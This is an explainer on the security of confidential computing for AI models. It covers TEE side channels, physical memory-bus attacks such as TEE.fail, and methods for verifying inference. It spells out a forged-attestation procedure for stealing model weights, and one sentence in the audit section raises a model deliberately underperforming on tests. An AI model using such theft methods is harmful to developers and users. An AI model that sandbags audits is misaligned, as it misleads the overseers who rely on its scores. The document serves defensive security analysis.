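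The attacker first has to find the entries by sending prompts of its own and observing which pages the program uses. For Llama 3.2, whose 128,256 tokens occupy 2,175 pages, this took about six hours. After that, the researchers needed to observe each victim's prompt only once. They tested 500 questions from a public dataset and used another language model to pick out the prompt from the text fragments they recovered. They scored each result as follows:

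similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the number of characters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one text into the other. The average similarity was 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. At 91.5%, a 60-character question would contain about five wrong characters, so it would usually be readable.

Both models have only a billion parameters, but a larger model would not offer more protection, because the attack targets the tokenizer, which typically runs on the CPU even when the model runs on GPUs. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is public for most open models and many systems built on them. The test CVM also had only one processor core. On a busy server that handles many customers' prompts at once, the law firm's contract would probably be harder to separate from the other prompts in the record.

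Neither Intel nor AMD treats this as a flaw to patch, according to *TDXRay* (2026). Intel advises developers to prevent such attacks in the software inside the TEE, and AMD describes the techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and they consider its slowdown acceptable. They also propose changing the hardware so that the cache labels each line with its encryption key's number, which would remove one source of the timing signal. For now, a server with every Intel update installed can still leak prompts if the developer has not changed the tokenizer.

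### Rebuilding a model from repeated ciphertext

Memory encryption is deterministic, so a host that can read the ciphertext can tell when a program writes the same value to an address again. This side channel may expose information about a model's weights, because the model repeatedly writes intermediate results that depend on them to the same addresses. The weights themselves seem safer than keys because they don't change after loading.

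*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used these repetitions to imitate neural networks protected by AMD's SEV. The attacker knows only the type of input a model takes and the type of task it performs. While the model runs, the attacker records whether successive writes to each address produce the same ciphertext. A neural network that the attacker trained in advance turns this record into weights for a substitute model.

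The researchers tested image classifiers and other models on datasets that included everyday photographs and chest X-rays. They generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, and these substitutes reached 77–97% accuracy on the original models' tasks. For a yes-or-no classifier, the attacker needed to observe only one run. The stolen weights do roughly the same job as the originals, but they are not a copy of the developer's file.

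The result does not carry over easily to the developer's 70-billion-parameter model. When the number of categories is unknown, HyperTheft divides a classifier with k categories into k yes-or-no questions and makes a substitute for each. A language model selects from perhaps 128,000 tokens at every step, so the attack would need 128,000 substitutes, each able to process the preceding text well enough to predict whether its token comes next. The attack also requires the model's arithmetic to use encrypted CPU memory. In the running example, the arithmetic uses the GPUs' HBM, which the host cannot read, and the encryption on the link to the GPUs does not repeat ciphertexts in this way.

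*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes another attack, which recovered exact weights but on a much smaller scale. It targets activation functions, which adjust the numbers passing between a network's layers. In many popular libraries, the memory accesses of these functions depend on their input. By tracking these accesses under Intel's SGX, the researchers recovered the first layer of a very small network. Neither experiment shows that an operator can extract a large language model through a side channel.

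Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 and the fixed pattern that TDX returns stop a host from collecting HyperTheft's data through software. They do not stop it from collecting the data by tapping the memory bus. On older AMD chips, the developer has to change the program so that equal values do not repeatedly produce equal ciphertexts. Schlüter and colleagues cite two further attacks, Relocate+Vote and Heracles, in which the hypervisor gets around the protection of address-dependent encryption by using an SEV-SNP function for moving pages.

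### Do patches restore trust?

The manufacturers argue that finding and fixing flaws makes the technology more trustworthy. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* points out that Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities from the 2026 review, and it presents the work with Google as a reason for confidence. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Unlike ordinary software updates, attestation lets customers refuse servers that have not installed a fix.

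Critics can point out that similar flaws often return. RMPocalypse and Fabricked both attacked the initial setup of AMD's RMP. In single-stepping, the host interrupts a CVM after every instruction to observe it more closely. Intel added a defence against this and improved the defence in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. *TDXploit* then single-stepped CVMs with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was better than without the defence. In August 2026, six months after Intel and Google published their review, Google Cloud reported new high-severity flaws in TDX firmware. The flaws could let the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a CVM's memory, and they affected all of Google Cloud's TDX machines until Google installed the updates.

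Vulnerability counts alone don't show which design is safer. Intel (2026) claims in its *2026 Intel Platform Security Report* that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. Intel competes with AMD, and the figure partly reflects how easily outsiders can examine each company's design. Schlüter and colleagues could investigate AMD's design because AMD has published documentation and source code, and they urge AMD to keep doing so.

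The delays are a stronger argument against relying on patches:

| Flaw | When the vendor learned of it | Publication | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | 3 August 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 254 days |
| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 228 days |
| MilanLaunchy | 6 January 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 126 days |
| Five flaws in TDX 1.5 | During a review from April to September 2025 | 10 February 2026 | About 4 to 10 months |

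The dates for BreakFAST come from Giersfeld and colleagues. Together, the AMD entries mean that for the 282 days from 3 August 2025 to 12 May 2026, AMD always knew of at least one serious flaw that its customers did not know about. Cloud companies may have installed fixes before publication.

Keeping a flaw secret normally protects users while the manufacturer prepares a fix. In confidential computing, the cloud company that has to install the fix is also the potential attacker, and it must learn of the flaw before its customers do. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The absence of known attacks is also less reassuring than usual, because the operator is often the one looking for evidence and a CVM may be unable to detect an attack.

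Intel's process adds another delay. Customers received the corrected TDX module between September and December 2025, but Intel planned to wait until after publication in February to start the process that lets them verify the update through attestation. A key service that relied on Intel's assessment could therefore have kept accepting vulnerable servers for months after the fix was available.

This matters more when the CVM is protecting model weights than when it is protecting the law firm's contract. The contract is in memory only briefly, so an operator has to exploit a flaw during that time, and a patch protects every contract sent afterwards. The weights are the same file every day, so an operator who exploits a flaw once can keep a copy permanently.

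## Can someone with physical access break in?

Someone who can open a server and control its operating system can break the protection of current Intel and AMD processors. In 2025 researchers did this to a fully updated server with equipment costing less than $1,000. They stole keys from memory and used one to forge attestation reports that passed Intel's checks. They did not read the plaintext in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but an attacker who can forge a report may not need to, because the developer's key service would release the key that decrypts the weights.

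### What an interposer sees

An interposer between a memory module and its slot carries everything the processor and the module exchange, so it can record the address and ciphertext of each read and write. Data that stays in the processor's cache never reaches the interposer, so an attacker who wants to see a value has to force it out to memory first.

The processor sends memory addresses unencrypted, so they are useful to an attacker by themselves. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues used them to follow which parts of memory a protected program was using. The same method might reveal which words of the law firm's contract a tokenizer is looking up. Hornetz and colleagues tracked a tokenizer's lookups this way through software.

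Because the encryption is deterministic, an attacker can use the ciphertexts to build a dictionary of known values for each address. This works well only when there are few possible values. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte model parameters or about 16 characters of the contract, and in either case there are far too many possible values for a complete dictionary.

Signing keys are easier to steal because of how programs calculate with them. ECDSA, a common signature method, needs a new secret number, k, for every signature. Many programs split k into short pieces and look up each piece in a table of precomputed values. If each piece has four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. An attacker who can match the ciphertext of each looked-up value to one of the 16 entries learns k four bits at a time.

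The private key, d, then follows from the signature, which is public. If h is the hash of the signed message, and r and s are the two halves of the signature, ECDSA calculates:

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Anyone who knows k can therefore calculate:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r

This arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number. In a toy version with the prime 23, let h = 4, r = 9, s = 18 and k = 5. Then s × k − h is 86, which leaves a remainder of 17. The private key is 7, because 9 × 7 = 63 also leaves 17.

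The attack therefore needs only one observed signature. Cryptographic libraries often use "constant-time" code, whose timing and memory addresses don't depend on the secret. This doesn't stop the attack, because the values the code writes to memory still depend on the secret.

### How TEE.fail stole the keys

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the newer type of server memory. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost at about $170,000. They argue that a hobbyist could do the same. They tested the attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers, and Intel says the research also applies to its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

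The attacker must control the host's operating system as well as the hardware. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, to run TDX. The researchers' equipment could monitor only one channel, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also used the operating system to force data out of the cache and to pause the protected program at the right moments.

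This requirement would hinder a technician who has no administrator's password, but not the operator, who already controls the host. Goodin (2025) notes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all market protection that is supposed to hold even after an attacker has taken over the operating system.

On Intel's processors, the researchers attacked the enclave that holds the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), because attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on that key. They extracted the PCK from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's verification gives. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by a practitioner at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

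On AMD's processors, the researchers extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running in a Zen 5 CVM. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it does not cover the memory bus. The researchers do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. *TEE Anchor* points out that Intel's SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where the attack can reach them. An attacker using this method on an AMD server could still steal the private key that the AI service uses for TLS and impersonate the service.

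Moving Intel's attestation keys somewhere safer would therefore not be enough. Chuang and colleagues showed this with Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all hold the same master key inside SGX enclaves. Without using the attestation key, they extracted the private key that one computer used to receive the master key, which gave them the master key. A developer that runs its key service in several TEEs, each able to pass the key to the next, would have a similar weakness.

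### What one stolen key can sign

Suppose an attacker has extracted a PCK from a server of its own and has obtained a copy of the developer's encrypted weights. It could then get the key to the weights as follows:

1. On an ordinary computer, the attacker creates a new attestation key and signs it with the stolen PCK. On a genuine server, only Intel's enclaves could do this.
2. The attacker contacts the developer's key service and receives a nonce.
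3. It writes a report that contains the measurement of the developer's approved program, the latest version numbers, and a hash of the nonce and its own public key.
4. It signs the report with the new attestation key.
5. The key service follows the certificates up to Intel's root, finds that the machine is fully updated and accepts the report.
6. The service encrypts the data key with the attacker's public key and sends it. The attacker decrypts all 140 GB.

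The attacker can write anything in the report without running a TEE or touching the cloud company's servers. The Ritual review describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still verified as UpToDate.

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that each Intel processor has its own key, so stealing one key compromises only that processor's identity. This does little to protect a verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor, because the verifier cannot detect that the key has leaked. The thief can use the key to sign any number of reports until Intel revokes the certificate or the verifier stops accepting it.

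Some of the projects named in the research disputed its relevance. Chuang and colleagues used their attack on BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and showed how a malicious operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory and that its real system was not vulnerable. But according to the Ritual review, BuilderNet admits only operators it has approved. Its defence therefore depends on knowing who runs the machines, as well as on the TEE.

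### A GPU report from another computer

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation check without running anything on a protected GPU. They targeted dstack, software from the company Phala for running applications in TDX. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged TDX report. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed the check this way while running without any TEE.

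An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can also bypass the GPU check, because the key service relies on the CPU's report to show that software inside the CVM has checked the GPU. The attacker can make it appear that this software ran when it did not. The GPU's report can then be genuine but describe a card in another building.

The attack by Chuang and colleagues endangers whatever the developer or the law firm sends next, because an attacker can use a forged report to trick them into sending a key or a contract to an unprotected machine. Weights already loaded on the developer's eight GPUs would not leak through this attack. The researchers did not extract NVIDIA's signing key, get past the GPU's firewall or read HBM.

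### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

The BadRAM attack (2024) works without an interposer by making a memory module report the wrong size. The processor gets this size from a small chip on the module, and according to SecurityWeek, an attacker can alter the chip's record with about $10 of equipment. If a 16 GB module reports 32 GB, the processor uses addresses for memory that does not exist. These lead back to the real memory, so two addresses reach the same place, an effect called aliasing. The attacker can then bypass AMD's access checks on one address by using the other.

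A check at start-up can catch this. *Rogue Memory*, the BadRAM researchers' account, explains that Intel's TDX and newer SGX already checked for such duplicates, and that AMD responded with firmware that validates the module's record.

Battering RAM (2025) uses an interposer that can behave normally during the start-up check and introduce duplicate memory addresses later. On Intel's SGX, this let the researchers read and change protected memory. Their university, KU Leuven, puts the cost at under €50 and says the attack also works on AMD servers. WireTap (2025) only records memory traffic. It used ciphertext dictionaries to extract an SGX attestation key, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory and Intel's TDX.

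| | BadRAM | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 and DDR5 | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | About $10 | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Active: a false size record creates aliases | Passive: records traffic | Active: an interposer creates aliases | Passive: records traffic |
| Result | Broke SEV-SNP | Extracted an SGX attestation key | Read and changed SGX memory, and compromised SEV-SNP | Extracted Intel's PCK and signing keys from an SEV-SNP CVM |
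| Fix | Firmware check at start-up | None | None for the servers attacked | None |

Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode as extra protection against aliasing. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but not on the third-generation Xeons on which the Battering RAM interposer worked. It also does not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks only read memory traffic, and authentication tags detect only changes to data.

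BadRAM needs the cheapest equipment but is not necessarily the most dangerous attack, because it has a fix. The two passive attacks cost more, but they exploit encryption that the manufacturers cannot change in existing chips. DDRop, the September 2026 attack, has since brought the cost of forging TDX reports below $200.

### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD replied that interposer attacks fall outside their threat models. Intel points out that Johnson and colleagues had already described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It did not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. TEE.fail did not change Intel's position.

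AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a notice about Battering RAM, says the company plans no mitigation. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about TEE.fail. NVIDIA encrypts the PCIe link to the GPU, but its white paper puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope.

Manufacturers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a valid attestation report, wherever the machine is.

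The manufacturers are right that they published the exclusion of physical attacks years before the attacks appeared, but a customer could easily have expected more. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as able to hide its computation from the cloud provider, which is how most people understand the technology. The provider always has physical access, so on current hardware this description is true only for attacks the provider could make through software.

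### Guarded buildings and lists of processors

A well-run data centre makes these attacks much harder. The Ritual review describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on the right server, gain control of the host and collect the data without anyone reporting it. But an insider may need only a short time with the machine, and KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

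Guards also protect the developer only if the machine is in the guarded building. An attacker with a stolen PCK can forge a report from anywhere, so the key service has to reject genuine processors that belong to strangers. The simplest way is to check each processor's identifier against a list of approved ones.

TEE Anchor does this with certificates. The organisation that owns a server reads the processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate containing it. The key service then checks the attestation report as usual and compares the identifier in the report with the one in the owner's certificate. A report forged with a stolen key fails this comparison, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, and the owner has not signed a certificate for that processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in the researchers' tests. The owner can also withdraw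 a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

AMD and Intel also have their own ways to show who owns a server. AMD issues cloud companies a signing key, called a VLEK, that identifies which company an SEV-SNP server belongs to. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a statement that a TDX or SGX machine is its own. The Ritual review reported in 2026 that the tools for Intel's scheme had not yet shipped, but by September *TEE Anchor* described them as part of Intel's attestation software. If an owner resets a server's SGX identity, the server's identifier changes, so reports made with a previously stolen identity no longer match it.

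These schemes all identify a machine's owner, but none detects an interposer that the owner or the owner's staff installed.

### Proof of Cloud

Location checks are meant to show that a CVM is running in a particular company's data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) does this with a TPM security chip that the cloud company certifies. Both the TPM and TDX keep measurements of the software that started in the CVM, and the developer checks that the two sets match. This is meant to stop an operator from combining a TPM report from a guarded building with a TDX report from a machine elsewhere.

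The researchers built a prototype on Google's cloud. It works only with TDX for now, because SEV-SNP does not record measurements after launch the way the method requires. According to *TEE Anchor*, a report from a physical TPM adds about 550 milliseconds, and one from a virtual TPM adds about 300. That delay matters little for loading weights once, but users of a law firm's software might notice it on every new connection.

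Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the data centre a trusted party. They argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible for ordinary customers' data but less certain for the weights of a frontier model, especially when the cloud company develops competing models. Even then, a theft that became public would be ruinous for the company.

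An alliance of blockchain companies also uses the name Proof of Cloud. According to the Ritual review, people currently verify in person that a given provider has a given processor. The alliance plans to add TPM checks and continuous monitoring, but neither was in use when the review appeared. Visiting every processor is practical for a small network but unrealistic for a cloud with many thousands of servers.

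The large clouds also differ in what they vouch for. According to the review, Azure signs a statement that a CVM runs on its infrastructure. Google signed no such statement for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines, although it was reportedly working on one. Someone could run Google's published firmware at home and get a TDX report that appeared to come from Google's cloud. A developer therefore can't assume that a well-known cloud signs such a statement.

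### Encrypting memory differently

A lasting fix for dictionary attacks is to encrypt each write differently, even when the data and the address stay the same. The processor could mix a counter into the encryption, as the older SGX for desktop chips did, but the counters take up memory. If every 64-byte line needed its own 8-byte counter, a server with 1 TB of memory would need 125 GB for the counters, plus space for the tree that protects them. More compact designs exist, but the processor still has to fetch and check the counters.

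Any redesign also requires new chips, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for them as unrealistic as of 2026. Even with such chips, addresses would remain visible on the bus, so a program whose memory accesses depend on a prompt could still leak information about that prompt.

The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort covered in the Ritual review, aims to develop open hardware that resists physical probing. One part of it, a four-year programme on its own, is a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny variations in the silicon. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations.

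### A reputable cloud, a bank and a hostile state

For a developer renting from a reputable cloud, the most likely physical attacker outside the cloud is someone who breaks into their own server and uses it to forge an attestation report. The developer can detect this by checking the report against a list of the cloud's processors, and the law firm's software can do the same before it sends a contract. The remaining risk is an insider with both physical access and control of the host. To reduce that risk, *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a neutral cloud, where guards protect the hardware and the owner has no stake in the computation.

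Using several clouds does not reduce this risk to the weights, because each cloud holds a complete copy. If each of five clouds had an independent 1% chance of a successful theft, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4.9%.

A bank that runs the model on its own premises is harder to defend against, because it owns the building, controls the host and can work on a server for months without interruption. A list of approved processors does not help, because the bank's processors have to be on it, and a location check would only confirm that the server is in the bank. The security of the developer's weights depends on the bank's honesty and its guards. A large bank has little reason to risk a lawsuit by copying the model, but a dishonest employee or an intruder might copy it. The developer could require sealed cabinets that detect tampering and send its own staff to inspect them, which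 would begin to address RAND's condition that the TEE itself resist physical attacks. The developer could also keep its most valuable models off customers' premises.

A hostile state could control the data centre, recruit maintenance staff at a reputable cloud, or tamper with servers before delivery. If it controls the data centre, the guards work for it and the price of the equipment is irrelevant. *TEE Anchor* excludes supply-chain tampering from its threat model and makes the owner responsible for physical security and purchasing. A server altered before delivery could still carry the owner's valid certificate.

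A state can also use the law to compel companies to help. The Ritual review points to national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The review argues that a government could obtain the encrypted data from the cloud company and the chips' root keys from the manufacturer, though it calls obtaining the root keys speculative. A power to demand records would not obviously let a government force a company to attach an interposer or surrender a signing root, but other laws might. A state that controls the building does not need the manufacturer's help, because TEE.fail extracts the key from the server itself. Buying or seizing one server that the developer's key service already accepts could be enough for such a state to obtain the weights.

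## Does attestation show what was computed?

An ordinary attestation report identifies the code that a TEE loaded at launch, but it does not show which model the code ran or what answer it produced. An approved program can show both by signing a record of each computation. Trusting that record still requires trusting the hardware, and the record does not cover computations run elsewhere.

### Four separate claims

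A provider that advertises confidential computing may seem to promise four things:

- **Secrecy:** nobody else read the data.
- **Code:** the server loaded this program.
- **Computation:** this model and this input produced this output.
- **Completeness:** the provider computed nothing else.

Any of these can be true while another is false:

| Case | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The approved program writes every contract to a log that staff can read | Code | Secrecy |
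| A CVM keeps its memory private but runs an outdated program, because nobody checked its report | Secrecy | Code |
| The approved program loads a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for | Code | Computation |
| A researcher publishes a prompt, an open model and its answer, and anyone can repeat the run | Computation | Secrecy |
| A provider signs correct records for 1,000 answers and runs another job on a different server | Computation | Completeness |
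| Inspectors watch a provider's only server run a single job, which uses the wrong model | Completeness | Computation |

Memory encryption and attestation mainly support claims that data stayed secret and that particular code was loaded. A customer who pays for a particular model also needs evidence that the model produced the results, and an inspector who wants to know everything a company has run needs evidence that no runs were left out.

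### Model M, prompt p and answer y

Suppose the provider tells the law firm that its 70-billion-parameter model, M, answered prompt p with y. The provider could save money by secretly storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. This would shrink the weights from 140 GB to 35 GB, so they would fit on fewer GPUs, usually with some loss of quality. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists other changes a provider might make without telling anyone, such as adding hidden instructions to the prompt.

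A launch report usually can't rule these out. Its measurement covers the operating system and the inference program, but the weights typically arrive later, so the measurement is the same whichever model the program loads. The key service lets the developer know that only an approved program received the data key, but the law firm still can't tell which model the program loaded, because the developer could have used that key to encrypt a different one. The launch report is also produced before the law firm sends its prompt, so it can't include p or y.

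The approved program can fill most of this gap:

1. It hashes the weights as it loads them. At 2 GB per second, 140 GB would take 70 seconds, once per start.
2. It creates a signing key and has the hardware put a hash of the matching public key in the attestation report.
3. It receives p, runs the model and obtains y.
4. It signs a record of the computation and returns it with the answer:

record = Sign(hash of M, hash of settings, hash of p, hash of y)

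The law firm checks the attestation report and the signature, then compares the hash of M with one that the developer or an auditor has published. It can later show the record to a court, together with p and y. If the record might become public, the program should add a random number to p and to y before hashing them. Otherwise someone could guess a short answer, such as "yes", and confirm the guess by hashing it.

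The record is only as reliable as the hardware and the program. Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a false record as easily as a false launch report. The program also has to run the same weights it hashed, and the GPU has to calculate correctly. If the record leaves out the settings, the provider could change the hidden instructions or the numerical precision without changing the hash of M.

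The provider could also mislead the law firm with a true record. It could run p 20 times with different random seeds, then deliver the answer it liked best with the record of that run. The law firm could limit this by choosing the seed itself.

### Auditing a model without seeing it

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use signed records to test a model whose weights the auditor never sees. Their protocol has three stages:

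1. **Preparation:** if the model is too large for the TEE that will run the audit, another TEE session compresses it and signs the hashes of both versions.
2. **Audit:** the developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and the program that runs the test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and releases only an overall score. It publishes the score in a public log, with a signed record that identifies the model and the test by their hashes.
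3. **Use:** a TEE that serves the model compares the weights with the audited hash and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model, prompt, answer and audit score.

The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own kind of TEE, with a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic requests:

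| | Enclave, four processor cores | Four cores, no enclave | L40S GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the paper's own prices, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for a CPU outside an enclave. Most of the extra cost over the GPU comes from using a CPU. The enclave slowed the CPU by only about 10%, but it also needed a larger rented machine, which doubled the hourly price. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times. Asad and Grunseid's later measurements on B200s, where confidential mode usually reduced inference performance by a few per cent or less, suggest that the overhead could be much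 lower.

The auditor learns that a model with a particular hash got a particular score on the auditor's own test. The developer can't see the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them. Releasing only a score protects the developer too, because the auditor's program runs beside the weights and might otherwise copy them into its results. But the auditor then can't read a surprising answer and ask a follow-up question. If the model deliberately underperforms on tests, the auditor would also get a genuine record of a misleading score.

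The prototype has other weaknesses. Amazon both makes the enclaves and runs the servers, so the developer and the auditor still have to trust it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several kinds of TEE so that each party can choose which one to trust, but each added TEE is another place the weights could leak from. The preparation record shows that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. In the paper's listing of the audit stage, the TEE signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although according to the text it signs all three. Software that followed the listing exactly would let someone change the score before publication.

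### Why a second run can give a different answer

Anyone who has the weights can check an answer without a TEE by running the model again on the same prompt. Rounding can make the two answers differ even when the provider is honest.

Computers store most fractions with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

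A GPU adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other customers' requests it is processing at the time. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. If two runs of the same prompt pick different tokens, they are continuing different texts from then on. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that sent the same prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, although it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

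Software that always adds in the same order can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware, and then an exact comparison works. But providers often use several kinds of GPU and their own software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still have to tolerate small differences.

A verifier can keep one different token from invalidating the rest of the comparison by feeding the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the model in a single pass and calculating what the model would have predicted at each position. A single pass also processes tokens about three to five times faster than generating them one by one.

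### Fingerprints and shared seeds

TOPLOC compares numbers from inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, since rounding affects large values less than small ones. It encodes their positions and sizes as a 258-byte polynomial, whereas storing the whole layer for those tokens would take 262 KB. The verifier recalculates the values with its own pass through the model and counts how many of the 128 have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size.

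Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 mismatches. Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28, while runs with hidden instructions produced at least 67 and runs with the wrong model at least 125. They found no false alarms and no missed changes in tests with models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Telling 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic was harder because the margin was small.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used the method while training a model partly on computers its organisers did not trust. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The organisers could also check only a random sample, because the computers' owners did not know which batches would be checked and lost their reward if one failed. If a provider cheats on 1% of its answers and each check is reliable, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching it.

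A provider can still generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the finished text through the promised model once to collect genuine fingerprints and pass the check. TOPLOC therefore shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' main method, checks the choice of words by fixing the randomness. Many inference programs add random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total:

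total = score + temperature × noise

If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they generate the same noise. Suppose the temperature is 1, and the verifier calculates totals of 2.2 for "valid", 2.1 for "void" and −2.5 for "purple", so it expects "valid". If the provider's answer has "void" instead, the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain, but if it has "purple", the gap is 4.7, which rounding almost certainly doesn't. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

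In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit models from unaltered ones almost perfectly at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Subtler changes, such as storing the attention cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With mixed GPU types and a 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

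A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the model's internal values with a random matrix that both sides know. It recognised a 4-bit model from only two tokens and sent 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints. But like TOPLOC, it does not check how the provider chose the tokens.

All three methods require the verifier to have the weights, so they suit open models or a developer checking its own cloud company. The law firm can't use these methods for a model whose weights are secret, and an auditor who received a copy of the weights would become another target for thieves. Running the verifier inside a TEE would hide the weights, but the check would then depend on the TEE's hardware.

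### Proofs that hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that a calculation is correct without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights but does not disclose them. It then translates the model's arithmetic into equations over whole numbers and produces a proof that the committed weights turn the input p into the output y. The verifier needs only the commitment, p, y and the proof. If the cryptography is sound, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

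Checking can be much cheaper than calculating because the verifier can test an equation at random points. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C for three large matrices. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is not the correct product, it will almost certainly fail this test. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the test takes about 200 million multiplications, while computing the full product takes about 550 billion. Proof systems extend the idea to a whole model and add cryptography that hides the values.

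Producing a proof takes much longer than verifying it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one pass of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 2.36 seconds to verify it. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proofs of only 16 tokens, produced on an ordinary processor, that took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger one. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and keeps the proof for each part of a layer below 4 KB, but it was tested only up to a model width of 768, less than a tenth of the 8,192 in a typical 70-billion-parameter model.

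Faster systems now run on GPUs. *Sable* (2026) compares them by proving time per parameter and token. Its figure for zkLLM implies about 0.4 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 13 minutes for a 2,000-token answer. Ong and colleagues had estimated 23 days. *Sable*'s own system needs about 15 to 24 milliseconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it uses a newer GPU. At that rate, proving the law firm's 10,000-token contract on the developer's model would take roughly six to nine minutes, and longer in practice because attention requires more computation as the text gets longer.

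*Sable* proves the computation but does not yet hide the weights. It reports that another system, FlashProve, does hide them and reaches a similar speed per active parameter on a much larger model, in a test with 1,024 tokens. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for a given token, which in some large models are only part of the total.

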